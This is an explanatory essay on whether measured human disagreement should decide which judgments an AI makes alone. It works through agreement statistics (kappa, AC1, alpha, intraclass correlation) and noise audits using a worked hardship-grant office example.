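# Using measured human disagreement to decide which judgments to delegate to AI

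## The proposal to delegate by agreement, and what it assumes

Delegation by agreement is a proposed way of choosing which judgments an AI may make alone. An organisation asks several people to judge the same cases independently and measures how often they reach the same answer. The AI then decides the kinds of case on which people nearly always agree, while people continue to decide those on which they disagree. Part of the appeal is that an organisation can measure agreement, whereas arguments about how far to trust a machine are rarely settled.

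Delegating a case here means letting an AI decide it with no person reviewing the decision before it takes effect. A case is not delegated if someone must still sign the AI's draft, even if that person always signs. A rater is anyone who judges a case, whether a professional, a paid annotator or a member of the public. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, raters who judge the same cases independently give the same answer.

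Suppose an office employs ten caseworkers to decide claims for hardship grants. Each claim goes to one caseworker, who approves or refuses it and, on approval, sets an amount of up to £2,000. To test the rule, the office gives all ten the same batch of old claims. All ten approve when the applicant has an eviction date and no savings, but they split six to four when the applicant has savings set aside for a parent's funeral. The office would then let an AI decide the eviction claims and leave the funeral claims with the caseworkers.

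The rule has to be applied to kinds of claim, or to a forecast of agreement, because finding out whether ten people agree about a new claim requires paying ten people to read it. One alternative is to use AI systems in place of the raters. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) describes a version of this for content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes). Five copies of one language model, each prompted with a different outlook, produce verdicts with reasons. If the verdicts match and the reasons are similar, the system accepts the verdict automatically. If the reasons are similar but the verdicts differ, which Wawer and Chudziak interpret as a likely conflict of values, the case goes to a person. Cases that carry high risk or a legal duty always go to a person.

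Disagreement among the copies is a rough stand-in for human disagreement. In a set of 600 posts that human raters had also judged, human disagreement averaged 0.75 or more (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the posts where the copies split. But it still averaged 0.64 on the 24 posts where the copies agreed for similar reasons, which are the posts the system would decide with the least process.

### What people say they want to hand over

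Using agreement to decide what to delegate is fairly new. Since the 1950s, engineers have divided work between people and machines mostly by asking which does a task better. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked instead what people would want. They had workers on an online labour platform in the United States rate 100 tasks on four factors: their motivation to do the task themselves, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the machine. The workers then chose a level of automation for each task, from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only).

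None of the 100 tasks had an average rating of full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, meaning that the AI leads and the person helps, and jury service averaged 1.4. Trust in the machine's ability correlated more strongly with willingness to delegate than any other factor did (0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert). The correlation with risk was too weak to be statistically significant.

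Agreement among raters was not one of the four factors. The respondents hardly agreed about what to delegate. Their agreement was 0.063 and 0.174 in the two versions of the survey, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the delegation rule, people would therefore have to keep deciding what to delegate. The survey is dated, since it was done before most people had used a chatbot, and Lubars and Tan expected the answers to change.

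### The case for the rule

If ten caseworkers read the same file separately and reach the same answer, that answer probably depends on something they can all find in the file and the guidance, and an AI can read both. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes the general form of this argument. It presents a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and it treats agreement above chance as evidence that a task is clearly defined and that the annotators share a signal. It advises using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little for the model to preserve. That threshold is low, and it is meant for deciding when to run the test, not when to delegate. The test also replaces only one annotator on a panel of three or more, whereas delegation removes the whole panel.

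There is good evidence that models agree with humans more on tasks where humans agree more with one another. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all PhD students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 published text-classification studies in political science and had 13 language models do the same. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were higher on the same tasks. The models also disagreed among themselves mainly on the texts that had split the students. When the students clarified a vague set of coding instructions, they agreed more with one another and with the models. They conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. This fits the rule rather well, and an eviction claim would be an example of a clear text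 with a clear instruction.

High agreement also makes the AI's mistakes easier to catch. Suppose the AI refuses an eviction claim that all ten caseworkers would approve. Any one of them who saw that refusal in a random sample could identify it as an error. A checker who saw a refused funeral claim could be much less sure, because four colleagues would have refused it too. Nakamura and colleagues note that when a model and a human label differ, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the case may allow both answers. Where people agree almost unanimously, the third explanation is mostly ruled out.

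### The same figures, read the other way

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew nearly the opposite lesson from human disagreement. He called much of it noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* (Nesterak) reports that executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing identical cases, but they differed by around 55 percent. Kahneman told a 2017 conference, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible" (Kahneman 2019, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*). One of his reasons was an old finding that a simple equation fitted to a clinician's own past judgments predicts outcomes better than the clinician does, which he explained by saying that the equation leaves out the noise.

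On this reading, the office should hand over the funeral claims first. Six caseworkers in ten would pay and four would not, so whether an applicant gets money depends on who opened the file. Kahneman would not have wanted caseworkers to routinely correct the machine, either. In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan reports that Kahneman said in 2018 that machines should have the last word, because people who can override an algorithm do so too often and on noisy impressions.

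The argument assumes that the machine is consistent. Kahneman's case was that an algorithm gives the same output when given the same problem twice, and an office can arrange for that. But two claims with the same facts are rarely worded the same way. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed a decision when only the surface of the text changed, for instance when social-media filler words were added. The most robust judge changed around 2% of its decisions and a Llama model about 12%. So the better models come close to the consistency Kahneman had in mind but don't fully reach it. A notice in the Michigan Law Review, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes his later book on noise, written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, for glossing over how AI works. Kahneman had himself become more cautious by 2021, when The Conversation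 reported his view that AI was not ready for many fields that require judgment.

A harder problem is deciding which variation is "unwanted". Kahneman was happy for film reviewers to differ, but he objected to variation inside an organisation that means to give consistent answers, such as a court or an insurer. A grant office surely belongs in that group. But the noise argument shows only that the office should have one answer on funeral savings, not what that answer should be. If the six and the four differ because the office never settled whether such savings count, an AI that always refuses will be consistent, but it will also have set the office's policy. The dispute may also become harder to see. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which risks hiding worthwhile disagreement on contested tasks.

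University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises experiments in which the legal scholar Eric Posner asked human judges and AI models which jurisdiction's law governed a complicated case. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules identically every time and without mistake. Kahneman would presumably have considered this reason enough to use AI. Posner still wants people to decide the close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

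### What agreement leaves out

Both readings take a measure of how much people vary and draw conclusions about how well people, or machines, decide. Some arithmetic shows how much is missing in between. It needs a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores accuracy, which may come from a later outcome, a test or an expert panel. A rater's error is the distance from that answer. Bias is the average error, the part that raters share. Noise is the spread of their errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. The two combine as follows:

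mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each rater's error is b + d, where b is the bias, or average error, and d is the rater's difference from that average. Squaring the error gives b² + 2bd + d². Across all raters, the middle term averages to zero because differences from an average sum to zero. The average squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², which is noise squared.

Suppose five caseworkers each set awards for the same two claims, and a senior panel with full bank records later puts the right award at £1,000 for each.

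| Claim | Five awards | Average | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £680, £690, £700, £710, £720 | £700 | −£300 | £14 | 90,000 + 200 = 90,200 |
| B | £800, £900, £1,000, £1,100, £1,200 | £1,000 | £0 | £141 | 0 + 20,000 = 20,000 |

The caseworkers nearly agree about claim A, perhaps because all five use the same outdated table of rents, but their mean squared error is more than four times as large as on claim B. Without the panel's answer, the office would see only that the spread is £14 for A and £141 for B, and under the rule it would delegate claims like A. The spread for A would still have been £14 if the right award had been £700 or £1,500. An organisation can measure noise without knowing any correct answers, which Kahneman counted as an advantage, but for the same reason the measurement cannot detect an error that everyone makes.

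Something close to this has happened in real ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a panel of three experts with a panel of five crowdworkers. Both had scored the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. Each panel was internally consistent, and one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Yet the correlation between the expert average and the crowd average was no higher than 0.072 on any quality. If both panels had been measuring coherence, their average coherence scores would have correlated much more strongly, so at least one panel was reliably measuring something else, though Narayanan does not claim to know which.

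The table also bears on Kahneman's argument. A model that reproduced the caseworkers' average exactly would award £700 on claim A, and the mean squared error would fall only from 90,200 to 90,000. On claim B it would award £1,000, and the error would disappear. Removing noise helps most where people disagree and their average is about right, but the office cannot tell from the spread alone whether the average is right.

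A real model's answers may also not match the average of any group of people. It could award £400 on either claim, and nobody could predict that from the five caseworkers' figures. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024), Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues found that two people judging whether a code change had fixed a flagged problem agreed at 0.80, while three of the best models of the time agreed with them at only 0.15. Those models are long out of date, but such gaps still appear on some questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an AI judge sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. Where two human coders agreed, the judge matched them in 84 to 96% of cases on most of the questions, but in only 44.9% on one that asked for a four-way distinction. The match rate rose to 85.2% when that question was reduced to whether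 the chatbot kept or dropped its claim.

Models can even be better substitutes on tasks where people agree less, contrary to the rule of delegating where people agree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some human raters with a language model and found that agreement barely changed for film ratings, which are a matter of taste, but fell for fact-checks of political statements. This comparison needs caution, because agreement has less room to fall where raters agree little to begin with. Across the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, models passed the replacement test in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings, even with the best prompting method for each, and the result depended mainly on the task.

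### The same question in training

Developers of language models meet this problem before their systems decide anything. They show a rater two AI responses and record which one the rater prefers. They use many of these records, called preference labels, to train a reward model, whose scores guide the training of another model. When raters disagree about a pair, the developer has a disputed label and must choose whether to count it in full, count it for less or throw it out. If the raters disagree because they were careless, the developer has a reason to collect more labels and average them. If they want different things from an AI, the average may describe a response that few of them asked for. Averaging also doesn't correct for a taste that the raters share, such as a liking for long answers, just as it didn't help with claim A.

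Somebody with enough bank records could work out what claim A deserved in the grant case, but a preference label, such as which of two condolence messages is better, may have no reference answer. Without one, the bias term has no definite value. Omar and colleagues still regard agreement of about 0.2 on such pairs as a sign that raters share something worth learning.

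## Measuring how far people agree

To delegate by agreement, the grant office has to measure how far raters agree on the same cases. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters gave the same answer. If two caseworkers decide the same 100 claims and match on 90, raw agreement is 90%. An applicant can read that as the chance the other caseworker would have reached the same decision.

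The two caseworkers would have matched on some of those claims by chance. Two people tossing coins match on half of all claims, and two people choosing at random among three answers match on a third, so raw agreement tends to look better when a form has fewer possible answers. It also looks better when one answer is very common. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement statistics, give the example of a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

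Kappa is a family of statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The best-known version, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

When two raters each approve or refuse, the agreement expected by chance is the product of their approval rates plus the product of their refusal rates. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

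Analysts calculate chance agreement rather than observe it, and Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the result depends on which model of random answering they choose. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sorted 100 utterances into two categories and agreed on 70. The corrected figure is 0.40 if both categories are equally likely by chance. It is 0.35 with Cohen's method, which uses how often each person chose each category, and 0.34 with Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the two people's rates.

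### One level of agreement, two kappas

The three models give nearly the same result there because neither category is rare, but their results differ more when one answer dominates. Suppose two caseworkers judge two batches of 100 claims each.

| | Balanced batch | Skewed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 85 |
| Both refuse | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second approves | 5 | 5 |
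| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The caseworkers disagree about ten of the 100 claims in each batch, so observed agreement is 0.90 in both. In the balanced batch, each caseworker approves 50 claims, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed batch, each approves 90, so expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

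In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. They also described a stranger effect, in which kappa is higher for raters who apply visibly different standards. Suppose two caseworkers agree on 60 claims out of 100. If each approves 70 claims, kappa is 0.05. If one approves 70 and the other only 30, kappa is 0.31, because raters with such different approval rates would agree less often by chance. Applicants are no better off, since the caseworkers still disagree on 40 claims. Pooling the two approval rates, as Scott did, lowers the 0.31 to 0.20.

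Some researchers dispute that the low figure in the skewed batch is a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* (2023) recounts a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who said that high reliability is very hard to achieve, on any measure, when nearly all the cases are alike. The grant claims support their point. When one caseworker refuses a claim in the skewed batch, the other refuses it only half the time (5 out of 10), but when one approves a claim, the other approves it 94% of the time (85 out of 90). In the balanced batch both rates are 90%. The raw figure of 90% doesn't show that the caseworkers in the skewed batch agree much less often on refusals than on approvals.

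Menzner and Leidner recommend that any overall coefficient, such as kappa, be reported with how common each answer is and how much people agree on each answer. These separate rates are probably more useful than kappa to an office deciding what to delegate, because wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals cause different kinds of harm.

Kappa becomes almost useless when nearly all the answers fall into one category. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) had raters score AI models that analyse maps and satellite images. The raters agreed about 13 of 14 models on one attribute and all 14 on another, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The first zero is correct if one rater gave every model the same score. The second can only be a convention, because the formula gives zero divided by zero when both raters give every model the same score.

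This is also why kappa is a poor way to rank kinds of case whose base rates differ. Suppose two caseworkers both approve 98 of 100 eviction claims and disagree on the other two, with each approving one. Kappa is −0.01. On 100 claims for lost wages, they both approve 35, both refuse 35 and disagree on 30, with each approving 15 of those. Kappa is 0.40. An office that delegated the kinds of case with the highest kappa first would start with the lost-wages claims, although the caseworkers disagree on 30 of those and on only two of the eviction claims.

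### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid this problem. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two approval rates. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess with even odds on the others, so they can agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing. Since nobody can tell which cases were guessed, Gwet estimates their share from the answers. The closer the answers are to an even split, the higher the estimate. In the balanced batch, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the skewed batch, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88.

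Supporters like AC1 because it stays close to raw agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100% of patients when diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. Their lowest kappa was 0.565 and the corresponding AC1 was 0.757, which seems a fairer description of people who rarely disagreed. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations with multiple raters giving yes-or-no answers, in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did.

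Vach and Gerke (2023) raise serious objections, however, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two raters with the same approval rate p would *disagree* by chance. For a given raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, even though chance matches become more likely. If two caseworkers each approve nine claims in ten at random, without opening a file, they match on 82% of claims. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.78. In a worse case from the same paper, two raters each approve 90% of claims and never refuse the same one. Their agreement is the lowest possible at those rates, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

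This is the more dangerous fault for delegation. A low kappa on eviction claims might mean the office misses some savings, but a high AC1 could lead it to automate a decision that its staff had been making without reading the evidence. A simpler correction sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no question, but it doesn't help much. It only rescales raw agreement, so it gives 0.80 for both batches. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting another as a check. Otherwise, an office that wanted to delegate could quote whichever number was highest.

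### More raters, grades and amounts

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but the grant office has ten caseworkers. Fleiss' kappa can compare all ten. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who give the same answer, averaged over cases. Its expected agreement is calculated from all the raters' pooled answers, so, as Artstein and Poesio note, it generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

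Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer. Ten caseworkers form 45 pairs. If nine approve a claim and one refuses it, 36 pairs match, so agreement is 80%. If they split six to four on a funeral claim, 21 pairs match, or 47%. That is close to the minimum for ten people answering yes or no, which is 44%, when they split evenly.

Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from research on coding the content of texts, starts from disagreement:

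alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* of two observers, Meg and Owen, who mark ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Of their 20 marks, 14 are 0s and 6 are 1s, so two marks drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or about 0.095, although Meg and Owen agreed on 60% of the items.

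Alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which suits an office where not everyone has time to read every claim. Claims that only one person has judged are left out of the calculation. The analyst also chooses how much each kind of mismatch counts. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers grade 12 items from 1 to 5. From the same grades, alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally, 0.815 if the grades are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if mismatches are weighted by the squared difference between the grades.

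Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two raters and ordered grades, giving partial credit for near misses in both the observed and the expected agreement. On a scale of refusal, part award and full award, two caseworkers one step apart get a credit of 1/2 with linear weights and 3/4 with quadratic weights, which penalise the square of the gap. In the study of geospatial models, the raters disagreed most about how easy a model was to access, but always by a single level. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than ordinary kappa.

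*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* proves that, on a scale with an odd number of grades, kappa with quadratic weights can stay the same however often both raters choose the middle one. On the three-step scale, this happens whenever one caseworker gives as many refusals as full awards. The office could then add a thousand claims on which both caseworkers made a part award, and kappa would not change.

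For amounts of money the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the awards that comes from real differences between claims:

intraclass correlation = variance between claims / (variance between claims + variance between caseworkers + remaining variance)

It comes in several versions, and *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* discusses how hard it is to justify choosing one. Suppose one caseworker awards £600, £800, £1,000, £1,200 and £1,400 on five claims, and a colleague always awards £200 more. The version for *consistency* leaves out the variance between caseworkers and gives 1, because the two rank and space the claims identically. The version for *absolute agreement*, in the formula above, gives 0.83. Applicants care about the £200, so the office needs absolute agreement. The 0.83 is also for a single rating, which suits the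 office because only one caseworker decides each claim. The version for the average of both caseworkers' awards would give 0.91.

The intraclass correlation has a version of the prevalence problem. If the values of the five claims were only £50 apart, and the colleague still paid £200 more on each, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.24. The office should therefore also report the typical difference in pounds.

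### Changing the answer categories

Letting annotators call a tie can make them appear to agree much less. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers and, for each pair, chose the better answer or called a tie. Alpha for five of the annotators was 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and the other chose an answer. On the answer pairs where neither of two annotators called a tie, Cohen's kappa between them ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, with a mean of 0.68.

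The figure of 0.68 leaves out every pair of answers that one of the two annotators found too close to call, and these were presumably the hardest. If the form had forced a choice, some of those ties would have become open disagreements, so 0.68 should not be taken as the annotators' real agreement. An office would have the same problem if it let caseworkers answer "ask for more documents" and then measured agreement only on the claims that both had decided outright.

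Adding labels to a task can also raise raw agreement. Menzner and Leidner consider tasks in which raters may tick several labels and count as agreeing on any label they both leave unticked. People shown the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck may disagree about which it is, but they will all agree that it contains no horse. Listing more absent animals raises raw agreement without making anyone better at judging whether the drawing shows a rabbit or a duck. But some unticked labels record important judgments, as when an aircraft engineer checks a part for cracks and leaves "cracked" blank.

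The figures in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) appear to be another case of the prevalence problem. Four language models, not people, labelled 1,139 AI answers to legal questions.

| Quality judged | Possible labels | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the supplied documents | 4 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
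| Correctness | 2 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa on faithfulness to 86% of answers being labeled "fully supported", which raises expected agreement. This explains why 84.3% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.379, but not why kappa is lower for faithfulness than for correctness, since expected agreement is the same for both. The models disagreed in 15.7% of comparisons on faithfulness and only 5.8% on correctness. A more likely reason for the gap is that faithfulness had four labels, including the awkward "partially supported".

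The labels were used to decide which of two answers a reward model should learn to prefer, and most of this disagreement hardly affected that decision. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the preferences from the other models' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. An office could similarly count only the disagreements that would change what an applicant receives.

### Where the thresholds came from

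Someone who has a kappa of 0.44 will want to know whether that is good. The usual answer comes from a table in Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four grades, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The two chose the same grade for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.208 and 0.297. When Landis and Koch counted neighbouring grades as agreement, the kappas rose to 0.596 and 0.789. The label for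 the same set of grades therefore changed from "fair" to "moderate" for the Winnipeg patients and from "fair" to "substantial" for the New Orleans patients.

That exercise had nothing to do with whether either neurologist could safely be replaced. The labels don't reflect how serious a mistake would be, or whether two people who agree are right. They also apply only to kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to researchers who use them for AC1, which is usually higher. For the clinicians with a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, doing so changed the label from "moderate" to "substantial".

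Researchers who build language datasets often use stricter cut-offs, treating 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was lower. In 2008 they used simulations to test whether the 0.8 cut-off suited machine learning. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the coders' errors were random, the network learned to ignore many of them and scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network reproduced this bias, and its test scores were higher than they should have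 been. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the pattern to be learned was weak.

A training set with a kappa of 0.5 can be more useful than one with 0.8, depending on what the coders disagree about. A delegation threshold would need to be justified by the particular decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and none of the familiar cut-offs were set that way.

### How many claims, and how many caseworkers

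Even a sensible threshold is hard to apply to a small batch. With the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced batch of 100 claims. For the skewed batch it runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which covers four of Landis and Koch's six labels. This interval is so wide because each caseworker refused only ten claims, so changing one or two decisions would change kappa a lot. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, the office would need about 140 claims like the balanced batch or about 830 like the skewed one.

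Kappa is least precise for the kinds of claim on which nearly everyone gives the same answer, which is a problem because those are the obvious candidates for delegation. Raw agreement works better for these claims. If two caseworkers match on all 100 eviction claims, the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 3%. Each kind of claim still needs its own batch, so an office with twenty kinds has to pay for a lot of reading.

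Published sample-size tables can suggest too few cases for deciding whether to remove human review. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee replacements, used one such table to set a requirement of 59 cases. That number was for testing kappa against a value of 0.50 with 90% power, and 0.50 would be a low bar for removing human review. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the variance formula many software packages use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement.

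Adding caseworkers and adding claims improve the measurement in different ways. If two caseworkers read a thousand claims, the office learns a lot about how those two compare but very little about the other eight. In a small panel, one unusual person can also shift the result. Casu and colleagues began with six annotators and left one out because that person agreed less with the other five (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56). There may be good reasons to do this, but an office that removed an outlier before measuring agreement would remove some of the disagreement it wanted to measure.

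All of these figures assume that raters work independently. The neurologists in Landis and Koch's example reviewed the records without seeing their own earlier diagnoses, and Casu and colleagues hid which model had written each answer and shuffled the order for each annotator. If caseworkers discuss the claims first, or can see a colleague's decision on the file, they will agree more even though the claims are no clearer. A draft decision from an AI would probably have the same effect, so the office should measure agreement before giving caseworkers such drafts.

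The cases also need to be somewhat independent of each other. Casu and colleagues' 120 pairs came from only 20 prompts, six per prompt, so an annotator who misread one prompt could have misjudged all six of its pairs. To allow for this when scoring the AI judges, the researchers calculated uncertainty over prompts instead of individual pairs. Likewise, if 100 hardship claims come from 20 households, the office should treat its sample size as closer to 20 than to 100.

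## Running a noise audit

In a noise audit, several raters independently judge the same cases, and the organisation splits the variation in their answers by source. The grant office can then tell whether one caseworker is more generous than the others on every claim, or whether each is generous to different applicants. Kappa and raw agreement only measure how often the caseworkers differ.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the procedure in their 2021 book, *Noise*. The organisation writes a small set of cases that resemble its ordinary work, and staff judge them alone and anonymously. Before the results come in, managers write down how much variation they expect, which makes it hard to claim afterwards that everybody already knew how much staff disagreed. Weeks or months later, staff judge some of the cases again, ideally without recognising them.

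Staff have to work independently, as with any measure of agreement. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Kahneman says that the case conferences many organisations already hold would make good audits if everyone judged the file before the meeting. Usually, though, one person prepares the case and presents a view for the others to agree with.

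### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total unwanted variation between people who judge the same cases. Level noise is the part that comes from differences in people's averages, as when one caseworker awards more on average than another. Pattern noise is the rest, which comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

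Suppose three caseworkers each set awards for the same three claims, in hundreds of pounds:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Caseworker B | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Caseworker C | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Variance between caseworkers | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 4.44 |

The variance for a claim is the average squared distance of its three awards from the claim's average. Averaging the three variances gives a system variance of 4.44. The claims' averages also vary, from 6 to 10, but the office excludes this variation because different claims should get different awards. The level variance is the variance of the caseworkers' averages, which are 6, 8 and 10, and it comes to 2.67.

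To find the pattern variance, the office predicts each award from the claim's average and the caseworker's usual generosity. A usually awards 2 less than the average, so the predictions for A are 4, 6 and 8, which A matched exactly. B is average overall, so the predictions are 6, 8 and 10, but B awarded 6, 10 and 8. C usually awards 2 more, so the predictions are 8, 10 and 12, but C awarded 8, 8 and 14. Four of the nine awards miss by 2, so the average squared miss is 16/9, or 1.78. The two parts add up to the whole:

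system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

40/9 = 24/9 + 16/9, or 4.44 = 2.67 + 1.78 after rounding

The noise figures are the square roots: £211 for the system, £163 for level and £133 for pattern. A review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books compares this to Pythagoras's theorem. Level and pattern noise are the short sides of a right triangle, so £163 and £133 combine to £211, not £296.

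A single round of judging can't separate a caseworker's settled views from that day's mood. C may always pay more for claims like claim 3, or may have been in a good mood when reading it, so the audit repeats some cases. Suppose a larger audit also found a pattern variance of 1.78, and that caseworkers' second awards each differed from their first by £100, as often up as down. The squared difference is 1 in the table's units. Both awards contain occasion noise, so the occasion variance is half of that, 0.5. The remaining 1.28 is stable pattern noise.

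### Audits of insurers and judges

The best-known audit is Kahneman's study of the insurance company whose underwriters differed by around 55% instead of the expected 10%. The 55% is the median gap between two underwriters' prices for the same invented customer, as a share of the average of the two prices. Two caseworkers would differ by that much if one awarded £725 and the other £1,275. The book, as quoted by Econlib, reports that 10% was also the median answer from 828 chief executives and senior executives in various industries. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) adds that the insurance company's claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts differed by 44% on average when they valued the same company from the same accounts.

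One of the insurer's senior executives estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both business lost to high quotes and losses on low ones. The audit alone could not establish that cost, because it showed that the quotes differed but not which were too high or too low.

Courts had noise audits earlier, though not under that name. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) reported an experiment with 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States. Each week for six weeks, the judges received five presentence reports, which describe the offence and the offender to the judge who will pass sentence. The first 20 reports came from real files, with names and dates changed, and were representative of the courts' ordinary cases. No judge received a case they had already sentenced.

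In one case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant at all. In each of the two most heavily punished cases, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave five years or less, so the spread did not come from a few eccentric judges. Parole would have narrowed the gap in time served. In the first case, the defendant would have become eligible after anything from one year to six years and eight months.

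Almost all the judges were relatively harsh in some cases and relatively mild in others, and Partridge and Eldridge could find no pattern that explained why. In later terminology, pattern noise was much larger than level noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think this is typical, except in asylum decisions, where they expect mostly level noise.

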